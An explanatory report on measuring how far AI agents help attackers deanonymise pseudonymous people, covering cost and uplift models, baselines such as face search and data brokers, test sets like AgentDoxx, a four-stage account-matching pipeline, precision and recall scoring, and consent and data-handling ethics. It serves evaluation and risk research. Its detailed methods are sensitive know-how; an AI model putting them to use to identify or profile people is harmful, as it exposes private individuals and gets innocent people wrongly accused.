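An agent's fees are fairly easy to work out. *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) priced agents that filled in an online survey. Where a company sold credits, the paper multiplied the credits used by the price of a credit and got about 5 cents a run for one agent and $1.81 for another. Where a $20 monthly subscription allowed 40 tasks, it counted 50 cents a task. Models run on the user's own computer cost at most the electricity. A survey is much shorter than an investigation, so the method is more useful here than the prices. Dividing the subscription price by the number of tasks allowed also assumes that the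 customer uses the whole allowance, and somebody with a grudge against one person may pay $20 for a single search.

Model fees may not be the largest cost of an investigation. *Profiling for Pennies* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports compiling a profile of a named person for under $3. In the example, the attacker's time makes up $32 of the $37 spent on each target. A free model would lower the cost per correct identification only from $74 to $64, while not having to check the names the agent proposes would lower it to $50.

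The result also depends on the investigator's wage. At w dollars an hour, each correct name costs 50w dollars by hand and 3.2w + 10 with the assistant. The assistant therefore cuts the cost nearly 15-fold at $50 an hour and under tenfold at $5. For a teenager who counts their time as free, a correct name costs nothing by hand and $10 with the assistant, even though the assistant cuts the time needed from 50 hours to 3.2. An evaluator should therefore report hours as well as dollars, and try several wages. *EULER* (2026), a study of AI agents for mathematical discovery, compares costs at different wages for experts. Its system cost 1.03 times as much per verified result as a direct search when experts earned $100 an hour, and 1.21 times as much at $400.

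That study reports 552 hours of one-time development separately from the cost of each task, which is a good precedent for pricing home-made doxxing tools. Spending 40 hours building a tool, at $20 an hour, adds $800 to the cost of investigating one person, or $8 per person if the tool is used on a hundred people. If the builder posts the tool on a forum, the next user doesn't pay any of that development cost.

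*EULER* also divides the median cost of a task by the success rate, but evaluators shouldn't use the median here. If nine investigations cost $10 each and a tenth costs $500, the median is $10, but the attacker has spent an average of $59 per investigation.

### When an attacker goes ahead

An attacker who wants a return should proceed when

chance of success × value of the target > cost of the attempt

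*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) states that, for criminals who want money, the average gain per attack, counting failures, must exceed the cost per attack, including the cost of finding people worth attacking. Dividing both sides by the chance of success shows that a target must be worth more than the cost per correct identification. The $1,000 and $74 in the example are therefore also the minimum a target must be worth for an attack to be worthwhile.

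A lower cost therefore exposes more people, as well as speeding up attacks that would have happened anyway. Suppose a large forum has ten members whose identities are each worth at least $1,000 to an attacker, and the number of members above a given value is inversely proportional to that value, so about 135 are worth at least $74. By hand, the attacker investigates ten people for $2,000 and correctly identifies two. With the assistant, the attacker investigates 135 for about $5,000 and correctly identifies 67 or 68. The cost per correct identification falls 13-fold, but the attacker spends more in total and about 34 times as many people lose their anonymity.

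The result depends heavily on how the value of identifying someone varies from person to person. If identifying a member of the forum is never worth more than $50 to anyone, a fall in cost from $1,000 to $74 exposes no one, but a further fall to $40 might expose most of the members. An evaluator who finds a small drop in cost should therefore ask how many more people would be worth identifying if the cost fell slightly further.

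Security researchers used this reasoning to explain why most internet users escaped attacks that were technically easy. According to *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), knowing the name of someone's dog might occasionally open a bank account, but learning the dogs' names of a million users would cost far more than the information is worth. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* adds that an attacker who spends effort on each victim has to ignore the vast majority of people and look for unusually valuable ones. An agent weakens both arguments because each lookup costs it little, even across a million users. In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) expect language models to let criminals attack many targets and exploit each one in depth, where human labour had forced them to choose between the two.

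Finding worthwhile victims is still a problem for some attackers. Herley considers a criminal who needs one attempt in twenty to pay off when only one person in 10,000 is a viable target. The signs the criminal uses to pick targets must be about 500 times more common among viable targets than among everyone else. A blackmailer looking for people with secrets has this problem, although an agent that reads everyone's posts cheaply may find better signs. Someone who is furious with quietharbour does not need to search, because her post has already made her the target.

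For attackers like that, an evaluator can take the value to be the most time and money they would give up for the name, rather than what they expect to earn from it. The previous section's ranges for the four attackers are a starting point. This extends the rule beyond Herley's model and that of Carlini and colleagues, which are both limited to criminals who want a profit. An investigator should also add the expected cost of a wrong name to the right-hand side, though this cost is almost zero for an anonymous participant in a crowd.

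### Four measures of uplift

Uplift can mean a lower cost, a higher success rate, less time or more people able to do the job. These measures often change together, but the invented cases below show how much they can diverge.

| Case | Without AI | With AI | Cost ratio | Change in success | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigator at $50 an hour | 10 hours, 80% succeed | 1 hour and $5, 80% succeed | 9.1 | None | 9 hours |
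| Novice at $20 an hour | 10 hours, 5% succeed | 10 hours and $5, 40% succeed | 7.8 | 35 points | None |
| Buying a known person's address | $10, 50% succeed | $1, 50% succeed | 10 | None | None |

The cheap address has the best cost ratio, even though nobody can do anything new as a result. The novice has the worst ratio and saves no time, but out of 100 novices with one target each, 40 now succeed instead of 5. The investigator could already do the work and can now take on many more targets.

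The number of people who become able to deanonymise someone also depends on how many are trying. Raising the success rate by one percentage point among a million users of a chatbot produces 10,000 more successes, while raising it by 35 points among a thousand users of an obscure tool produces 350.

Carlini and colleagues' experiment on half a million emails from the energy company Enron shows the same disagreement in real data. An older scanning program found slightly more than 300 passwords for $1.50, or about half a cent each. Language models found over 600 for $60 to $100, or 10 to 17 cents each. Carlini and colleagues calculated that the language model was the better buy if a password was worth more than 40 cents. They assumed that removing false positives costs nothing, which favours the older program because its precision was just under 70%, against more than 95% for the language model.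 An attacker who had to check each password would therefore switch to the language model at a lower password value.

Cost ratios are also unstable when people rarely succeed without AI. If novices spend $200 on each of 20 targets and correctly identify one, the cost is $4,000 per correct identification. A second lucky guess would halve that figure, and it would be infinite if they identified no one. Evaluators should report the success counts with any ratio and choose the main measure before the test starts. For novices, the change in how many succeed is usually the most informative measure. For an organisation with thousands of targets and a fixed budget, the cost ratio is more useful.

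### What attackers could already buy

A large uplift may only mean the evaluator chose a weak baseline. Suppose novices name 20 of 100 people from photographs using a search engine, 45 when they can also pay for face search, and 50 when they have face search and an agent. The agent has added five successes, but an evaluator who compared the last group with the first would credit it with 30.

Face search is cheap and needs no training. PimEyes' *Face Recognition Search Engine and Reverse Image Search* is open to anyone and advertises results in under five seconds. Dataconomy's *PimEyes*, a product listing from November 2025, gives prices from $29.99 a month. According to TechShark's listing, also titled *PimEyes*, that plan allows 25 searches a day, and other plans cost $79.99 and $299.99, with unlimited searches on the most expensive. Someone who used the whole $29.99 allowance would pay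 about 4 cents a search, but an attacker with one photograph would still pay $29.99. FaceSearch's *Find where your face appears online* offers a free trial and plans at $5 a week, $20 a month and $50 a month. FaceCheck.ID's *Reverse Image Search* sells credits and advertises that it finds a person's social media profiles from a photograph.

These services also make mistakes, so the baseline should include the cost of checking their results. PimEyes advertises 99.5% accuracy, but Michigan Public (2023) reported that some of its results showed people unconnected with the search. A face search can't help identify quietharbour until the investigator has a photograph of her.

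People-search brokers, which sell addresses, phone numbers and relatives' names, matter more for dossiers. An evaluator should record what a broker charges on the day of the test, including any subscription that follows a cheap trial. An agent's dossier will contain some facts that an ordinary keyword search would have found. Chen and colleagues separate these from facts that a model infers from context and facts that it assembles from several sources. The agent is likely to provide much uplift only for inferred and assembled facts.

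The main baseline group should also get a list of the available services, because an attacker who had never heard of face search gains a lot from an agent that suggests it. A second baseline group without the list would show how much of the agent's benefit comes from telling people about services they could already have bought.

Whether older AI belongs in the baseline depends on the purpose of the measurement. An evaluator measuring AI's overall effect on anonymity should leave it out. A company deciding whether to release a new model should include it, because the company needs to know what the model adds to those already available. Erol and colleagues measure this as the fall in the lowest cost of any existing method, including human experts. If last year's agent already identifies people for $90 each and a new one does it for $74, the new agent lowers the cost by $16, even though it is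 $926 cheaper than working by hand.

Commercial services are starting to include agents too. In September 2026, news sites reported that Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police, was testing a research assistant called InquiryIQ. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) says the tool follows a face search with automated research on the person's online identity, background and associates. *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* (Lacsina), citing WIRED, adds aliases, employers, addresses and social media accounts. Clearview says the tool is a prototype that it has not released to police, and that a person must verify the results. Neither article gives a price, an error rate or a measured time saving, so InquiryIQ doesn't yet belong in any baseline. If Clearview releases it, evaluators will have to add it to the baseline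 for police forces, but not for novices, who can't buy Clearview's searches.

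## Building a test with known answers and no victims

An evaluator can't score an agent that tries to name quietharbour without knowing who she is. If she has told nobody, the evaluator can find out only by deanonymising her, which is the harm the test is meant to measure. If she has linked her account to her real name, the evaluator can easily check the answer, but she is no longer typical of people who rely on a pseudonym. Lermen and colleagues describe this as a general obstacle in the field, because anonymity hides the true answers from researchers as well as attackers.

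### Interviews without an answer key

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews in which an AI interviewer asked professionals how they used AI at work. The company had removed some identifying details. The interviewer also asked the 125 scientists in the group to describe a recent research project.

Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used a language model to pick out the 24 scientists who discussed published work, then had an agent search for the publications. The agent returned seven matches with very high confidence. Li compared the interviews with the publications by hand and accepted six of the matches. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes.

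In Li's study, the agent matched six of 24 interviews to publications, though the result is often quoted as six of 24 scientists identified. A match to a thesis identifies the interviewee because a thesis has one author, but a match to a paper with five authors leaves five candidates. The 24 were also the scientists most exposed to this method, and six is under 5% of all 125.

Lermen and colleagues later ran their own agent on 33 of the scientists, and it proposed 11 names. The researchers rejected two because the interviews contradicted the scientists' public profiles, and counted the other nine as correct. They acknowledge that nobody can fully verify the accuracy of either experiment.

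*AGENTDOXX* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. The first pass gave a confident result for 124, but in 60 of these the agent had only found Anthropic's dataset, and in three it had found a business, which left 61 named people. Wen and Li repeated the search up to four times for each person and kept a name only if it came up in at least three of the four runs, at least twice with high confidence. They also rechecked the 60 interviews where the agent had found the dataset, and added one person found by a less direct method. They ended up with 43 verified matches, or 3.4% of the interviews.

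Repeating the search is a good way to remove lucky guesses. If a particular wrong name has a 10% chance of coming up in each run, it will come up in three or more of four runs only about 0.4% of the time. But if the description fits a stranger better than it fits the real interviewee, the stranger's name may come up every time, so an answer "verified" by its consistency can still be wrong.

The 43 matches also don't show how many people the agent missed. Even if all 43 are right, the agent found 72% of the identifiable people if there were 60, but only 7% if there were 600. The same 3.4% could come from a strong agent and well-redacted interviews, or from a weak agent and interviews in which a better agent could later identify many more people.

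### Five kinds of test set

Evaluators have five main ways to get known answers. Most make identification look easier than it would be against people trying to stay hidden.

| Test set | Practical size | Realism | Likely bias | Who could still be harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consenting volunteers | Tens to a few hundred | High | Flatters the attacker if cautious people refuse | Volunteers and their relatives |
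| Public profiles stripped of identifiers | Hundreds | Fairly high | Flatters | Account owners, whom nobody asked |
| One account split in two | Thousands | Moderate | Flatters | Account owners, if the data leaks |
| Synthetic interviews based on real people | Hundreds | Moderate | Mostly flatters | Real people with invented words attached to them |
| Wholly fictional people | Unlimited | Low, unless the invented web is very rich | Either direction | Nobody, if the agent can't reach the live web |

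**Consenting volunteers** can confirm facts that no public record settles. One volunteer recruited by Paleka and colleagues confirmed that a dossier had exposed an infidelity the volunteer "thought was well hidden". An outside checker could only have marked the claim as unproven. Volunteers can also supply pseudonymous accounts that they really keep secret, which makes them the best available test of whether agents can identify an account's owner.

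Using volunteers takes a lot of their time. Antipov reports that the average dossier ran to 12,800 words, or about 50 minutes of reading. The agent compiled dossiers on about 140 people in that study, and 89 of them read theirs fully and completed the questionnaire. Their ratings overstate the agent's accuracy if the others dropped out because their dossiers were full of mistakes, and understate the harm if the others dropped out because they were upset. Volunteers may also deny true but embarrassing findings, which makes the agent look less accurate than it was.

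**Stripped profiles** are made from the posts of people who have revealed their identities. Lermen and colleagues took 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. A language model summarised each person's posts, removing names, handles, personal websites and code repositories but keeping institutions, interests and the names of acquaintances. The agent received only the summary, so it couldn't find the account by searching for an exact sentence from the posts.

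Lermen and colleagues say that these people are much easier to identify than most owners of pseudonymous accounts. Somebody whose account links to her CV has little reason to be vague about her employer. They still expect the rate of wrong guesses to carry over to real attacks, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrongly more often about ordinary people. That is plausible only if the agent also gives up when it should. Everyone in this test has a public page, so it barely measures what the agent does when the right person can't be found online. An evaluator could create such cases by blocking the pages that name some of the targets.

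**Split accounts** provide many test cases with certain answers, because the evaluator knows that both halves of each account came from one person. Lermen and colleagues split the histories of users of Reddit, a large discussion site. In one experiment, they separated 9,781 people's posts in a general film forum from their posts in smaller film forums. In another, they split 5,000 people's comments by date, leaving a year's gap between the halves. Users don't need to have revealed their names, so these sets can include private people. The researchers also added 5,000 people whose second half was missing, to see whether the attack would wrongly match them to somebody else.

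The two halves of a split account are more alike than two separate accounts would be. Quietharbour's forum posts and her running posts have only the night shifts and the bad knee in common. If an evaluator split her forum history in two, both halves might mention the ward, the canteen and her son. The film experiment was easier still in one respect, because the researchers kept only people who had mentioned at least one film in both halves. Split accounts also test only identity resolution, not naming.

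**Wholly fictional people** can stand in for children and others who can't safely take part. The evaluator also decides how many clues, forged posts and namesakes to include. But Lermen and colleagues say it isn't clear how to construct realistic synthetic data for deanonymisation. A fictional nurse, for example, needs race results, a staff newsletter and a sister who posts photographs, as well as thousands of other people whom an agent might mistake for her. The test will overstate what the agent could do if every clue is planted so that it can be found, and understate it if the invented web lacks the forgotten pages that real people leave behind.

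The agent also has to search only the invented web. On the live web, a fictional night-shift nurse with a bad knee may match a real one, and the agent would then wrongly identify the real nurse.

An evaluator who can afford two test sets should probably use a large, cheap one to compare agents and a small group of volunteers to check whether the results hold for people with real secrets.

### How AgentDoxx works

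**Synthetic interviews based on real people** are a compromise between real and fictional targets. Wen and Li built AgentDoxx, a set of 822 such interviews, because Anthropic's real interviews had no known answers. They worked in five steps:

1. They collected people from r/IAmA, a Reddit forum where users announce who they are and answer questions. They kept 822 people who had linked to at least one working page with usable information about them.
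2. A language model read those pages and listed facts about each person, such as their job, projects and location.
3. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote an interview with each person about using AI at work. The eight questions came from an analysis of ten of Anthropic's real interviews. The model had instructions to describe employers and publications without naming them.
4. Two other models looked for wrong occupations, contradictions and exposed identifiers. People then reviewed every interview that either model had flagged.
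5. The reviewers redacted the interviews according to what each detail revealed about the speaker. They removed a company's name if the speaker had founded it, for example, but could leave it in if the speaker only worked there. They removed all names of people.

Wen and Li then checked whether the synthetic interviews sounded real. Thirty people each judged ten interviews from a set of 50 synthetic and 50 real ones. They were right 49.3% of the time, no better than chance, and called about 70% of each kind real.

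The judges' failure shows that the conversations sound natural, but not that they contain a natural number of clues. The model was told to work in as many facts as possible without spoiling the flow, and it included about 52% of the listed facts in some form. Nobody can calculate the same percentage for the real interviews, because nobody has a list of facts about their anonymous subjects. If real interviewees give away less, results on AgentDoxx overstate how well an attacker would do against them.

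The choice of people probably inflates the attacker's success rate more. Journalists, filmmakers, company founders or chief executives, professors and actors make up 57% of the set, and everyone in it chose to introduce themselves to strangers. Wen and Li warn against treating their results as an estimate for the whole population. The risk varies even among public people. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. According to Wen and Li, this is because a professor's publications and affiliation point to one person, while an actor shares credits with a large cast.

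The scoring is also generous, because a model could offer several names and its answer counted as correct if any of them was right. An attacker who receives three names still has to choose between them, so AgentDoxx's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how many accusations would be true. To estimate that, an evaluator needs the precision of the individual names, which is the share that are correct.

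### Separating memory from search

Wen and Li tested 15 configurations, each a model with particular reasoning and search settings, and asked each to identify the interviewee. Models with search could use it up to ten times per interview. The researchers removed search results from r/IAmA because these could have revealed the answer. The best five configurations identified the interviewee correctly in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews.

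Four of the models ran both with and without search. Without it, three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still named 15% to 28% of the interviewees, while GPT-4.1 Mini, an older model, named 2.8%. With no web pages to read, the models must have relied on what they learned in training. Memorisation is therefore a confound, because a high score may reflect either an agent's skill at investigating or training data about the people in the test.

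Letting a model search doesn't remove the problem, because the model may search for a name it already suspects. Wen and Li counted a case as corroboration if the model searched for the right name before any result had shown it, and as discovery if the name appeared in a result first and the model searched for it afterwards. For Kimi K3, one of the open-weight models, corroboration accounted for 22.4% of all interviews and discovery for 19.1%. The split was also almost even for GLM-5.3 Flash. For Google's Gemini models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, discovery was three to five times as common as corroboration.

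Wen and Li then took search away from Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash and repeated the interviews each had got right. The models still named about 80% of the people they had corroborated, but only 25% and 18% of the people they had discovered. Two agents with nearly the same overall score may therefore pose very different threats to quietharbour. She has never written about herself under her own name, so a model is unlikely to remember her. An agent that mostly discovers people probably has a better chance of finding her than one that mostly corroborates.

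Lermen and colleagues faced the same problem with Hacker News and Reddit, which they suspect are in most models' training data. They point out that their attacks improved when the models reasoned for longer, which suggests that memorisation didn't fully explain the results. This is weak evidence, because longer reasoning may also help a model recall a name. Switching off search is a more direct check for memorisation. They add that memorisation doesn't make the threat less real, since attackers benefit from it too. That is true for people the models have memorised, but it doesn't justify applying the result to people who aren't in the training data.

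An evaluator should first run every target without search and report separately how many the model could already name. It also helps to include people whose posts and public traces appeared only after the model's training ended.

The logs of what each model retrieved are just as useful. Once the right name had appeared in a search result, the models identified the person in 91.2% of cases. The figure was above 88% for every configuration except Llama-4 Maverick, at 80.2%. The hard part was getting the name into the results. Even the best configuration, GPT-5.6 Terra at its highest reasoning setting, retrieved it for only 53.3% of the interviews, and its accuracy was 48.1%. Roughly,

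accuracy ≈ share of targets retrieved × share recognised once retrieved = 53.3% × 90% ≈ 48%

If Terra had recognised everyone it retrieved, its accuracy would have risen by only about five points. If it had retrieved everyone and still recognised 90% of them, its accuracy would have been about 90%. The second estimate is too optimistic, because the people it did retrieve were probably the easiest to recognise. Some names also appeared in the results only because a model had typed them in from memory.

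Retrieval still looks like the main bottleneck, and searching for longer didn't reliably improve it. The five best configurations had almost the same accuracy, although their average running times ranged from 41 to 258 seconds. A better search index or access to a broker's records might therefore help an attacker more than a cleverer model would. An evaluator who records only right and wrong answers can't tell whether an agent failed to retrieve someone or failed to recognise them. That matters because a new search service could expose everyone the agent failed to retrieve, without any change to the model.

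### Consent, storage and secrecy

A volunteer can agree to an investigation of their own life but not of their family's. One dossier that Paleka and colleagues produced linked a volunteer to her father, although neither had written publicly about the relationship. Another described how a volunteer's father had disappeared from the family home. Antipov mentions a third that revealed a relative's stay in a psychiatric institution. The problem extends beyond web searches. Bot Mutiny's *Harvard Study Reveals AI Smartphone Privacy Leakage* (2026) describes a study of 465 participants' phone data in which the system also made accurate inferences about people they knew.

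Banning the agent from reading about relatives would spoil the test, since a sister's photographs are often the easiest way to find someone. Researchers can't ask every relative for consent in advance, because the agent may find some whom the volunteer has never mentioned. A reasonable compromise is to get consent from partners and other adults whom the questions directly concern. The agent can read other relatives' pages, but software should remove what the agent learns about them from the dossier before any researcher sees it.

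Consent also has to cover the particular use. In *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026), a study of an AI agent in group chats, the researchers didn't treat being in a chat as consent to message analysis. They asked for that permission separately and let participants withdraw their data later.

Li and Anthropic disagreed about what the interviewees had agreed to. Within a day of the release, Li suggested that Anthropic hide the dataset, at least temporarily, and ask participants for consent again. Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts and that it had advised them to leave out identifying details if they wanted anonymity. It called its redaction "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Li points out that the interview script for the general workforce had promised not to attribute anything to participants personally. Some scientists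 had criticised colleagues or described uses of AI that might break their institutions' rules. By 8 January 2026, Anthropic had clarified the dataset's description but done nothing else.

The researchers who attacked the interviews couldn't ask the interviewees' permission either. Lermen and colleagues note in their defence that Li had already carried out a similar attack. But they estimate that they found 50% more matches than Li, so they did more than repeat the earlier exposure. Such attacks can be justified as a warning to whoever published the data, but they are a poor choice for routine measurement because they put real people at risk and don't give reliable scores.

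ETH Zurich's ethics board approved the study by Lermen and colleagues. Wen and Li's institution approved theirs as exempt, a US category for research that doesn't need a full review. A board that mainly sees surveys may not think to ask about relatives or wrongly named strangers. *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people question an AI about its identity, had a more suitable review. A committee in a UK government department reviewed research ethics and data protection together, and considered whether the study needed a data protection impact assessment (a written analysis of the risks to people whose data a project handles).

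An agent's logs can be as sensitive as its answers. When AgentDoxx's models had retrieved the right person but settled on a different answer, that answer named a specific wrong person 81.6% of the time. A leaked log could therefore start a campaign against somebody who was never in the test. Search queries also go to outside companies, and a query that combines a volunteer's name with a secret pseudonym reveals the connection. The consent form should mention this risk. The evaluator should store names apart from the posts or interviews, limit who can open the logs and set a date for deleting them.

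Li withheld the detailed prompts and code, and Lermen and colleagues withheld their code and processed data. Wen and Li withheld their interviews and the answers, partly because the interviews attach invented statements to real people. They all argue that publishing the findings adds little risk, since attackers can already use the same models. Keeping working code private is still sensible, because attackers then have to build their own. But outsiders then can't check whether the researchers removed identifiers thoroughly or matched names fairly.

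Wen and Li are designing a hosted service that would give other researchers controlled access to AgentDoxx, with safeguards against revealing identities. If the service also keeps the interviews and answers out of future training data, evaluators could keep using the same test on new models that haven't memorised it.

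## Scoring an agent that works alone

An agent that receives quietharbour's posts can name her, name somebody else or abstain, and a useful score has to keep these outcomes apart.

Suppose a test has 100 accounts, and public sources contain enough to identify the owners of 60. One method always guesses, and it names 45 owners correctly and 55 wrongly. A more cautious method gives only 32 names, and 30 of them are right. Recall is the share of identifiable people whom a method names correctly, so it is 75% for the first method and 50% for the second. Precision is the share of the names given that are right, so it is 45% for the first and 94% for the second. The first method looks better on recall alone, although it gives 55 wrong names and the second gives two. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist, told Firstpost that because AI systems often link identities wrongly, "people are going to be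 accused of things they haven't done".

Many methods attach a confidence score to each name, and the evaluator can choose a threshold below which a name counts as an abstention. Raising the threshold usually raises precision and lowers recall. Two methods can therefore be compared fairly only at the same precision, so an evaluator should report recall at a fixed high precision, such as 90% or 99%. A method makes one false accusation for every nine correct names at 90% precision, and one for every 99 at 99%. Crowds tolerate more errors than that, so the evaluator should also report recall at a lower precision, along with the number of people wrongly named.

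An evaluation should count refusals separately from abstentions, where the agent gives no name because the evidence is too weak. A model that refuses may have had plenty of evidence, and an attacker who rewords the request may get the name. Lermen and colleagues counted refusals and abstentions together when scoring their agent on Anthropic's interviews, so their total of 22 doesn't show how often the evidence was too weak.

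### Naming people on the open web

For their main test of an agent, Lermen and colleagues used the 338 Hacker News profiles they had stripped of direct identifiers. The agent searched the web for each person and named 226 correctly, a recall of 67%. It named 25 people wrongly and abstained on 86, which leaves one profile unaccounted for. Its precision was 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 93%.

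Each profile cost $1 to $4, so the whole set cost $338 to $1,352. Divided by the 226 successes, that is about $1.50 to $6 per correct identification, which includes the cost of failures but not of checking the names. An attacker who can't tell the 226 right names from the 25 wrong ones has to check all 251. If each check took an hour and cost $20, checking would add $5,020 and raise the cost per correct identification to between $24 and $28.

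The agent did less well in two smaller tests on Reddit users. The first had 25 academics whose usernames revealed their real names. The agent named 13 correctly and five wrongly, for 52% recall at 72% precision. The second had 36 people who had posted their LinkedIn pages in a forum about software careers. The agent named nine correctly and one wrongly, for 25% recall at 90% precision. Lermen and colleagues think recall was lower in the second test because many of these people wrote about software in general and never mentioned an employer or a project. The 90% precision is based on only ten names, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%.

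Each of these tests gives only one precision figure and one recall figure. Lermen and colleagues couldn't raise the threshold to see how many people the agent would still name at 99% precision. They also couldn't separate the model's contribution from that of the search engine, whose workings are hidden. Results can also change from run to run, and Wen and Li found that this happens particularly when the person has a common kind of job, such as freelance 3D character artist. Evaluators should therefore report how often the answer changes.

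### Matching accounts in four stages

To get a full curve of precision against recall, Lermen and colleagues built a second system that matches two fixed collections of profiles without using the web. Its main test was finding a hidden account. They started with 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for each person's account among about 89,000 Hacker News users. The system works in four stages:

1. **Extract.** A language model summarises what each person's posts reveal about them.
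2. **Search.** Software turns each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar descriptions, and shortlists the 100 candidates closest to the target.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model picks one candidate from the shortlist or abstains. A stronger model then examines that one pair.
4. **Calibrate.** The system gives each match a confidence score and discards matches below the threshold.

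At 99% precision, the full system found 45.1% of the accounts. Without the reasoning stage, it found 4.4%. The classical method, adapted from Narayanan and Shmatikov's attack on the Netflix ratings, found 0.1%, or one person.

Reasoning effort mattered only when the precision requirement was strict. At 90% precision, the stronger model found about 55% of the accounts with low effort and 54% with high effort. At 99% precision, it found 36% with low effort and 45% with high effort. The extra effort apparently helped it tell true matches from near misses.

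Recall at 99% precision can depend on very few mistakes. Finding 45.1% of 987 accounts means about 445 correct matches, and 99% precision then allows only four wrong ones. If a few more wrong matches had received high confidence scores, the threshold would have had to rise, which would have excluded many correct matches too. The same paper reports a recall of 33.0% for what appears to be the same setting, without explaining the difference. The published confidence interval for the higher figure, 42% to 48%, doesn't account for this kind of instability. An evaluator should repeat the whole procedure on a new set of people before relying on the result.

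Two further experiments used split Reddit accounts. The table shows the share of accounts matched.

| Experiment | Targets | Candidates | Classical method, 99% precision | AI system, 90% precision | AI system, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn profile to Hacker News account | 987 | 89,000 | 0.1% | 54.2% | 45.1% |
| General film forum to smaller film forums | 9,781 | 9,781 | 0% | 8.5% | 2.8% |
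| Earlier comments to later comments | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.2% | 67.3% | 38.4% |

The film result is much weaker because the system could use only films, estimated ratings and dates. It still linked about 270 people, or 2.8% of 9,781.

The 38.4% in the last row was possible only because the attack had thousands of targets. A model compared the proposed matches two at a time and ranked them all by plausibility, instead of judging each one separately. Without this ranking, recall at 99% precision fell to 20.3%. An attacker looking only for quietharbour has no other matches to compare hers with, so the lower figure is the relevant one. In the film experiment, however, the ranking gave worse results than ordinary confidence scores, possibly because a smaller model made the comparisons.

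### A weak classical baseline

The 450-fold increase from 0.1% to 45.1% is a poor measure of uplift because the classical baseline was weak. To use the classical method on Hacker News, Lermen and colleagues had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes, such as a programming language, a city or an employer, which leaves out most of what people write about themselves. Even without a precision requirement, the method ranked the right account first for only 5.1% of people.

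The same approach works well on the kind of data it was designed for. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) went back to the Netflix ratings in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*. They drew pools of 1,000 subscribers and gave each method between two and eight of a target's ratings, with errors added to the scores and dates. With eight ratings, the classical method found the right subscriber 98.8% of the time at its better setting, and an agent running GPT-5 did so 99.0% of the time. With two ratings, the classical method's rate fell to 60.2% and the GPT-5 agent's to 79.2%. An agent running Claude 4.5 found the right subscriber only 53.3% of the time with two ratings, and its results varied widely between samples.

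On tidy data, AI added almost nothing when the attacker knew eight ratings, but a good deal when the attacker knew two. It also saved the attacker the work of designing a matching program. The gain was far larger on ordinary posts, but a person can read those too. A resentful colleague looking for quietharbour would never have filled in 332 boxes about her, so uplift should be measured against what that colleague could find by reading the posts.

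### Amount of text and number of candidates

People who write more are easier to match. At 90% precision, the system in the film experiment found 3.1% of the people who had mentioned one film in both sets of forums, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. At 99% precision, the figures were 1.2% and 17.0%. The overall result was low because nearly half of the users shared only one film. An average over all users would greatly understate how easily someone who has posted for years can be matched.

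The third experiment leaves out people who write little. Lermen and colleagues kept only Reddit users with at least 200 comments over at least three years, and at least 100 comments in each half of the account. The 67.3% result therefore applies to regular users, and someone who has posted six times should expect a much lower risk. Quietharbour's four years of posts make her more like the regular users, but she has written nothing under her own name, so an attacker has to match her posts to a newsletter and a few race results. These contain far less text than the other half of a Reddit account.

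Larger pools make matching harder, but only slowly. At 90% precision, the LinkedIn system found 68.3% of accounts among 1,000 candidates, 63.2% among 10,000 and 55.2% among 89,000. Search without reasoning fell from 47.6% to 26.6% over the same range. Lermen and colleagues fitted a straight line to recall against the logarithm of the pool size N:

recall (%) ≈ 98.35 − 8.88 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in the number of candidates lowers the attacker's score by about nine percentage points. The line gives a score of 45% for a million candidates and 27% for 100 million. If learning which region the target lives in cuts the candidates from a million to a thousand, the score rises by about 27 points.

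The fitted line may not hold at those sizes. The largest pool tested had 89,000 people, so the figure for 100 million depends on the trend continuing over a thousandfold increase. The reasoning model receives only 100 candidates per target, and as the pool grows, the right person is more likely to miss the shortlist. The 89,000 candidates were also all active on one technical forum, and nobody knows whether a pool drawn from the general population would contain more or fewer close lookalikes. A similar line for the Reddit users, fitted to only three pool sizes, gives about 35% for a million candidates, ten points lower than the LinkedIn line. Lermen and colleagues say this extrapolation is coarse and needs large margins of error.

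### When most targets have no match

In all of these results, every target had a true match among the candidates. As with the employer searching 1,000 staff for ten forum writers, precision falls when most targets have none. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for how far it falls:

Precision(π) = π·TPR ÷ (π·TPR + π·FMR + (1 − π)·FPIR)

Here π is the share of targets who have a match in the pool. The other three terms are rates:

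- TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of targets with a match whom the attacker names correctly. It is the same as recall.
- FMR, the false match rate, is the share of targets with a match for whom the attacker gives a wrong name.
- FPIR, the false positive identification rate, is the share of targets without a match for whom the attacker gives any name at all.

Precision is the share of targets the agent names correctly divided by the share it names at all. TPR and FMR depend only on people who have a match, and FPIR only on people who don't. An evaluator can therefore measure the three rates once, at a fixed threshold, and calculate precision for any value of π.

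Take an invented tool with a TPR of 0.50, an FMR of 0.05 and an FPIR of 0.02, and run it on 10,000 accounts.

| Share with a match (π) | Right names | Wrong names, match exists | Wrong names, no match exists | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 500 | 0 | 91% |
| 0.1 | 500 | 50 | 180 | 68% |
| 0.01 | 50 | 5 | 198 | 20% |

In the last row, four out of five accusations are false, although the tool names only 2% of the people who have no match.

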